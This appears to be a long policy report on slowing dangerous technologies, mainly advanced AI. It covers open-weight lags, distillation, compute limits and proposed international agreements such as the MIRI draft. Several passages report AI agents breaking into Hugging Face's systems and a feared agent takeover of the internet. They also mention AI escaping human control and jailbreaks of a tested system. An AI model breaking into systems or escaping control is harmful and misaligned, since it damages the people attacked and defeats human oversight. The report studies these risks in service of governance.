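*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is still informative. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, negotiators had bracketed all of its main provisions as disputed. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that was. Early on Saturday, supporters offered to negotiate an "instrument" that would include prohibitions but might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

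The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Russia and the United States can therefore each block a treaty again in 2028, and armies can keep developing the weapons in the meantime.

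A majority vote would have produced a stronger text but would not have made Russia or the United States sign it. Some observers and former military officers want supporters to consider negotiating outside the convention, which worked at least partly for landmines. After talks under the same convention produced only weak limits on landmines, a group of states negotiated a complete ban on antipersonnel mines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The United States barely used such mines for the next 25 years, but it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Since then, five European countries that border Russia have left the treaty because they think they may need mines to defend themselves.

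## When progress is led by many dispersed actors

Treaties and inspections are less useful when many people can build a technology without a government's help. How serious this problem is depends on three numbers, which often differ: how many actors can advance the technology, how many can copy an advance, and how many can use the result.

| Technology | Who can advance it | Who can copy an advance | Who can use it |
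|---|---|---|---|
| EUV chipmaking machines | One company and its partners | Perhaps one state-backed project, after many years | A few chipmakers |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Many mathematicians and programmers | Anyone with the code | Anyone with a computer |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories | Many laboratories | Fertility clinics with willing patients |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet, and at first perhaps a few laboratories | Anyone who obtained a living sample | Anyone who obtained a living sample |
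| The most capable AI | About three companies | Several more developers, within months | Customers, or anyone with enough chips if the model is open-weight |

A pause delays a technology's first arrival only until someone outside the agreement develops it, so the delay depends on how many outsiders can advance the technology. After a dangerous capability arrives, the ease of copying it determines how long only a few actors have it. The number of users matters most when one careless or malicious person could do great harm.

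### The unilateralist's curse

With enough actors, one may take a step that nearly all the others think is a bad idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

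None of the scientists in the example is malicious. Each estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. Whoever makes the most optimistic estimate effectively decides for the group, and the larger the group, the further that estimate tends to be from the truth.

If each of *n* actors independently goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2 percent, this is 9.6 percent for five actors and 86.7 percent for 100. The chance also grows with time. If five actors each have an independent 2 percent chance of going ahead every year, the chance that at least one does within twenty years is also 86.7 percent, which is one reason stopping a technology is much harder than delaying it.

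The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but in practice researchers read the same papers and listen to the same colleagues. If 100 researchers work in ten laboratories and each follows the head of their laboratory, they make only ten independent decisions, and the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 18 percent. If all 100 relied on a single risk assessment, the chance would be 2 percent, but an error in that assessment would lead all of them to go ahead.

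Shared norms can help by lowering *p*. If disapproval, lost funding or fear of prison reduced *p* to 0.2 percent, the chance for 100 actors would again be about 18 percent. Making 100 actors as safe as five would require reducing *p* to 0.1 percent. However, one enthusiast who ignores the norm can undo the restraint of the other 99.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by going ahead only if a majority agrees. With five actors who each have a 2 percent chance of wrongly favouring a project, the chance that at least three do so is less than one in 10,000. But deferring requires the actors to know who the others are, and to hold back when they sincerely believe the others are wrong. Sharing information is also risky, since a warning can give the idea to people who had not thought of it.

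### Strong encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with keys of about 40 bits, short enough for an attacker to try every possible key. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

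By then, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning its printed code. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of its restrictions in January 2000.

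The controls did not stop determined people from getting strong encryption, but they delayed its everyday use. Most people would accept whatever encryption came with their web browser rather than look for PGP. Netscape, the leading browser maker, gave foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with this version in eight days using borrowed computers. Many websites still accepted such weak keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. The controls shaped ordinary software because a few companies supplied it, and some of the effects outlasted the controls by fifteen years.

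### Heritable gene editing

Changes to the genes of an embryo can pass to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born in 2019. The organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that such births would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions. Chinese guidelines also ruled out the practice but carried no serious penalty. Several American scientists knew of the plan, and some advised against it, but none warned the public.

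Governments then reinforced the norm. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry said it was too early. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited implanting edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed it. In the seven years after the 2018 announcement, nobody else publicly reported a birth from an edited embryo.

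Many laboratories can edit an embryo, but a birth also requires willing parents and a clinic prepared to risk its licence. Demand is low because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and a healthy one implanted. A lack of reported births does not prove that clinics are holding back, since a clinic could keep a birth secret. Interest is also growing, and in 2025 American start-ups raised money for research on embryo editing. That same year, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

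### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and cells almost always use only one. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The bacteria might then spread uncontrollably.

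The scientists thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. In 2025 researchers discussed possible limits at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. None of these steps created inspections or penalties.

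Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line. Mirror proteins could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down. A mirror ribosome, a version of the machine that cells use to make proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a step towards a mirror cell.

Restraint was easier because no laboratory could yet make a mirror bacterium. Nobody had to close a factory or give up a product, and chemists could make small mirror molecules without using mirror bacteria. Rabitz expects early agreement to be difficult because the countries with most of the expertise want to keep their advantage. In this case the experts saw little advantage to keep, and a disaster would harm them along with everyone else. But making a mirror bacterium will get easier as tools improve. Suppose five laboratories could make one in 2040 and 100 could in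 2060, and that under a norm against it each still had an independent 2 percent chance of trying. The chance that at least one would try would be about 10 percent in 2040 and 87 percent in 2060.

### How far behind the followers are in AI

Few companies can advance the AI frontier, but many developers are close behind. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, with Google just behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of the developers close behind the frontier release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they cannot take back copies that people already have.

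On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released. Several major open-weight models since 2024 have been two to six months behind at release.

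Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Some developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests.

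All these figures compare released models, so they understate the lead of a company that withholds its best model for a few months. The Chinese model Kimi was only three months behind on Raschka's measure, while Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States, though the two estimates use different methods.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Distillation saves the developer much of the trial and error that went into the strong model.

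In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training a mid-sized model. It trained one model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and another of the same size on the outputs of its much larger R1 model, a method called distillation. The first model solved 47 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, and the distilled model solved 73 percent.

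A company can refuse to sell access to its models, but this is hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers of open-weight models can't restrict access by blocking accounts, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without one.

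### Algorithmic efficiency and compute limits

Developers also find ways to reach the same capability with less compute, for example by choosing better training data or changing a model's design. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index and used about an eleventh as much compute. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and distillation may explain some of the reduction.

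In December 2026, Anthropic said that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, counting both initial and later training. These included some models that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

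backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored projects could be closer to dangerous capabilities than people had assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26. Nesov is right that the important number is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities, which the disclosure does not give. But whatever that number is, it will probably fall.

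Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run at a fixed compute limit would achieve after one year what had needed six times as much compute when the limit took effect, and after 15 months what had needed ten times as much. To keep its original effect, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two.

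The real rate could be lower, especially for small projects. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. They used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of 10^25, and covered only the initial stage of training.

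One explanation for the gap is that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, so a project with little compute may gain less from the leaders' discoveries (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). The table shows how much this matters for a fixed limit.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Equivalent compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the limit allows 100 times as much |
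|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 6 times the limit | 36 times | 216 times | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 1.9-fold | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 7.2 years |

An agreement could also slow algorithmic progress by limiting the compute that developers use for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Halving research compute would therefore slow progress by about 27 percent, and a sixfold yearly gain would become roughly 3.7-fold. Cutting it by 90 percent would reduce the gain to about 1.9-fold. These numbers depend heavily on the exponents. The limit would also have to cover every developer whose discoveries might spread.

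Falling compute needs also make the unilateralist's curse worse. If five developers can afford to train a dangerous model today, many more will be able to in three years. A limit that covers only the original five will then miss most of the developers who could train one.

### Ways to slow the spread

A pause by the leading developers would also slow followers that mostly copy them, as in Gan's model. The fairly steady lag of open-weight models is consistent with such copying, but also with followers doing their own research at the leaders' pace. Only a long pause would show which explanation is right. Leaders can meanwhile disclose less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of its strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted information that could speed up other developers. These redactions may protect Anthropic's lead, but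 they also make it harder for outsiders to judge how fast AI is progressing.

Governments can also regulate the intermediaries that users rely on, much as export controls worked through browser companies and gene-editing rules work through clinics. Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and storing them at one byte each takes at least fourteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Most users therefore have to rent computers, and cloud companies could check who their customers are and refuse to host certain models.

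This works less well when a model is small enough to fit on a single computer, or when a customer can rent from a company in another country. Regulation of open-weight models also has gaps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. A voluntary White House programme for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

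Even if a technology's spread is inevitable, people can prepare before it happens. Carlsmith doubts that a ban on advanced AI could last for decades, partly because many actors could develop it and research on algorithms is hard to restrict, and therefore wants safety research to continue during any pause. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open-weight model that can find them. AISI warns that defenders have less time to do this as the lag between closed and open-weight models shrinks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

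Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such defences could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their methods in a week as criminal gangs can.

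Suppose a hospital needs nine months to fix the flaws a new model can find, and open-weight models catch up six months after its release. The hospital is exposed for three months. If the developer gave the hospital's software suppliers access three months before release, they could finish in time, as long as nobody stole the model and open-weight developers did not catch up sooner on their own.

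## Proposed agreements to limit advanced AI

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would take effect while only a few developers can reach the AI frontier. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published in November 2025. The agreement would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

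Other designs are less drastic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers pause only if auditors judge a model too dangerous. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to make countries regulate their own developers. Finke mainly studies how an agreement should end, and recommends terms for one that caps training compute.

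| Design | What it limits | Who must join | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification plan (2023) | Civilian AI from badly regulated countries | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | National regulators and customs authorities | No date set |
| Conditional treaty (March 2025) | Large models that fail an audit | The United States and China | Each government at home | No date set |
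| MIRI draft (November 2025) | Training, chips and research | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Members, by force if necessary | When superintelligence would be safe |
| Finke's agreement (July 2026) | Training compute | NATO members and China, by assumption | Members, mostly through damage to a cheat's reputation | First phase lasts five years |

### Limits on training, chips and research

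The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

Developers could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A lower limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. Many of these are open-weight, so governments cannot recall them but can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

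Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 66 times as much compute as the main limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because they expect better algorithms to get more out of each operation, and they assume a threefold gain every year. At that rate, a training run at the limit could match GPT-5's by mid-2029. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, it could do so by the end of 2027.

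The draft also gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters that had to move could keep using their chips remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly break the main limit. But it could reach the limit on retraining older models in about ten weeks.

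Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to trace these small groups through sales records, mandatory reporting and informants. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

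Limits on compute would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

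To check for forbidden research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. However, millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI. This is probably the draft's weakest point, because such a group would not need a large data centre or a famous scientist.

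### How the MIRI draft treats members and outsiders

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the draft's Executive Council. Each could veto decisions, and together they could amend the agreement without other members' consent. A technical body would run the monitoring, and its director could tighten limits for 30 days in an emergency.

Under the draft agreement, members could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and forbidding interference with their satellites and other remote monitoring. As Acheson and Lilienthal thought in 1946,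 voting rules matter less than how one great power responds to a violation by the other.

Countries that did not join the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If there were credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The council would review the attack, and other members would have promised not to retaliate if it was necessary and proportionate.

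This treatment of outsiders is harsh because a halt lasting decades has to include nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, losing much of what it needed to build advanced AI. A government determined to leave might refuse. The draft acknowledges this in its discussion of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

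### What could defeat the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote that governments were not yet worried enough to accept their agreement, so they described starting with smaller steps, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The United States and China would then notify each other of large training runs and later accept binding limits.

Waiting could make an agreement harder to enforce, because the draft mainly controls the creation of new models. It reflects the view, as of August 2025, that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If models can speed it up, inspectors must also check what people use them for, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. By October 2026, METR was assessing how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, so a new version of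 the draft would probably need stricter rules on use.

The agreement could also fail because of a secret government project or a country that never joined. If leaders suspected such a project, they might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. They could do so fairly quickly, because the draft lets people keep their chips and run existing models. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade or more to react, but everyone would lose the benefits of the chips.

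### A pause that depends on audits

The conditional treaty would restrict far fewer projects. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the compute threshold at which regulation begins ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of ten thousand. They would have government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, set the threshold and revise it as algorithms improve.

These institutes would test models above the threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings as well as their answers. Other auditors would check each company's security and risk management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military AI too. Unlike some proposals, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

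The case for this approach is that it delays only models that look dangerous. But auditors have to recognise the danger in time, and the science of testing AI is immature. AISI has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. A bad result can also be ambiguous, since a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The MIRI draft sets a low fixed limit on the expectation that developers will not know beforehand which training run will be dangerous.

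Another difficulty is that each institute would mostly judge companies from its own country. An American institute might have to halt the leading American developer while Chinese officials assured it that Chinese models were safe. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but national governments would still have to enforce a pause.

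### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to set up an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. To qualify, a country would need adequate laws and regulators able to enforce them. In one version, developers would need a licence to train models using more than 10^24 operations, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence.

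Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. For example, a carmaker could not sell a car in a certified country if the car's software came from a model trained in an uncertified one. Certified countries could also stop exporting AI chips to uncertified countries. Governments already use similar pressure in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

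The plan cleverly enforces these trade restrictions by threatening to revoke the certificate of any country that fails to apply them. International punishments often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this plan, governments would have to make a special effort to avoid punishing an offender. But if a country with an important market left, others might drop the restrictions too, and the system could collapse.

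National regulators would inspect companies in their own countries, so an international inspector would be less likely to learn a developer's secrets. Countries without the necessary expertise could ask the proposed organisation to inspect companies for them. However, customs officers would struggle to tell which model somebody had used to write a product's software. The plan was mainly meant to steer civilian AI and leaves out military AI. Losing customers also may not deter a government that wants AI for power rather than profit. Governments have not set up the organisation.

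### How an agreement should end

None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes conditions for ending the whole treaty. This is a serious gap for AI because governments may support limits for different reasons. If one government fears losing control of AI and another fears mass unemployment, they could disagree about when the danger has passed.

A precise condition can also be misleading. Members might agree, for example, to relax the limits once testers could no longer make a model produce harmful answers. Finke describes a system that was tested for about 3,000 hours, during which no one found a method that worked on all ten test questions. After its developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the condition were instead a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

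Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. These would have to address AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose the limits first, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

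This gives governments an incentive to join before they agree on what would make AI safe. But a country that expected to win a race could wait five years and then refuse to extend the agreement. Developers could also stockpile chips in the meantime, as in Gan's model of a pause, so the agreement might delay dangerous AI by much less than five years.

A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its vital interests. Finke chose this period by imagining a country outside the agreement that has enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. A member that gave notice when construction began could exceed the limit by the time the outsider's data centre was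 ready. If it had to give twelve months' notice, the outsider could have an eight-month head start.

Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawal, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. A short period gives members less warning when another member leaves to race for frontier AI. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

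### Objections to the nuclear model

Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have suggested that AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn disagree in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI has no ingredient that suppliers can control so tightly. Chips come closest, but smuggling, Chinese production and better algorithms make controls on them less effective.

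They also argue that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better AI system makes a country only slightly more powerful. AI also has far more civilian uses. They would rather improve existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation, than build a system to stop AI from spreading.

The point about ingredients is partly right, but the contrast with nuclear technology is smaller than it suggests. Kemp found that many countries could build centrifuges without much help, yet few built bombs. Chip smuggling would also be harder if China, the main destination, were helping to prevent it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven. Much of their disagreement with the MIRI draft is therefore about whether superintelligence is a realistic danger.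 If the danger is not realistic, the certification plan is much closer to what they want.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Limits on AI could delay medical cures and economic growth, as Barnett and colleagues fear. If advanced AI would prevent a fifth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would mean about 120 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 7.5 points. The case for delay is stronger if future generations are counted, but it also depends on how likely the extra time is to make AI safer.

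The MIRI draft would reduce the benefits lost to a halt by letting people keep using existing models and develop AI for specific purposes, such as discovering drugs. It says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. It proposes an agreement that can last longer because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for keeping the option of a long halt, but a weaker argument for committing now to one that lasts decades.

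### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An agreement strong enough to stop superintelligence would give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could approve training methods, limit chip production, and change the rules for everyone else. Each could also veto a finding that it had unjustifiably attacked another country. Smaller countries might reasonably see this as joint rule by two powers.

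Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their draft at least divides power between two governments, and they think narrow legal authority and openness could limit abuse. But the comparison assumes that somebody would otherwise build and control a superintelligence. It does not show that a milder agreement, or one that gave smaller countries a vote, would be worse. An international monopoly on development would concentrate power even further.

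Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes these dangers seriously and still favours preparing to slow AI development. Carlsmith argues that if humanity would lose control of AI without more time for safety research, people need some way to get that time. Governments should therefore develop the means to slow down before they know whether they will need them. Carlsmith also thinks governments should be willing to conclude that the available restrictions would do more harm than good, even if some risk from AI remained. For example, badly designed limits could provoke a backlash or lead to a sudden burst of progress when they ended.

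Carlsmith is also more hopeful than many people about rivals' incentives. In the earlier example, two countries may each prefer to hold back if the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But the situation is a stag hunt only if both governments believe the danger is real.

### Testing the designs against the six premises

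All four designs rely on the premise that choices can change AI's course, but they differ in how they use the other five.

| Premise | Certification plan | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft | Finke's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful states accept limits | Likeliest, since regulators stay national | Uncertain once a leading company has to pause | Least likely without great fear | Easier because members can leave |
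| Leaders are few and far ahead | Less important than market size | Necessary for a long pause | Most important at the start | Necessary for five years |
| Outsiders join or fall behind | Trade restrictions push them to join | Few specific measures | Chip bans, sanctions and force | Diplomatic pressure |
| Members can check compliance | Regulators check companies | Auditors need deep access | Chips are feasible, research is hard | Compute is feasible |
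| A body can run the agreement | New certifying organisation | Network of national institutes | Council with two vetoes | New organisation sets conditions |

The certification plan depends most on getting outside countries to join. If too few large markets joined, an uncertified country could sell its AI elsewhere and would have little reason to change its laws.

The conditional treaty's most important premise is that some organisation can run it. The institutes would have to recognise a dangerous model before it did harm, and persuade their own governments to stop a company that those governments might be proud of.

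The MIRI draft agreement depends most on verifying compliance. A lack of political will is the bigger obstacle now, but MIRI wrote the draft for governments already frightened enough to sign. They would still need to detect small research groups that break the agreement, for decades, and missing one could be disastrous.

Finke's agreement depends most on its members staying well ahead of outsiders for five years. Scher and colleagues think a joint American and Chinese pause would gain only a couple of years. Including NATO countries such as Britain and France might lengthen that lead somewhat. If outsiders still caught up within five years, members would have to slow them down, persuade them to join or start leaving the agreement.

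## What governments and companies have agreed on the pace of AI

By early December 2026, no agreement between states limited how capable an AI model could be or how much compute its developer could use. Some companies had made promises about their own work, and the United States and China had agreed to talk. The United Nations had set up a scientific panel and a forum for governments, and a small group of countries and companies had signed a voluntary declaration.

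| Effort | What it commits anyone to do | Who checks | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Give evaluators access much like an employee's | The evaluators | Safer training methods |
| Anthropic's training delay | Start training its next model at least six weeks late | Anthropic, with evaluators inside | A few days' delay, perhaps a safer model |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Keep each new frontier model out of AI research for 14 days | Anthropic, with evaluators inside | About a month's delay if it continues |
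| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Hold talks and set up a line for discussing incidents | Nobody | Fewer misunderstandings |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Involve people in military decisions | Nobody | Changes in how armies use AI |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Publish a yearly report and hold meetings | Nobody | A shared view of the risks |
| Paris Call | Have models tested "where appropriate" and share alerts | Outside testers, if signers use them | Safer models at some companies |

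### Company promises

Some AI company leaders supported the employees' open letter of summer 2026. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan among the signers. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

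Anthropic committed to only one of the essay's three steps, admitting outside evaluators. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Regulators do something similar when they place supervisors among a bank's staff. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Evaluators do not slow development themselves, because the company still decides what to do about their findings. But if companies later agree on a slower pace, they will need people inside who can confirm that everyone is keeping to it.

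Coordination between companies is legally harder because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

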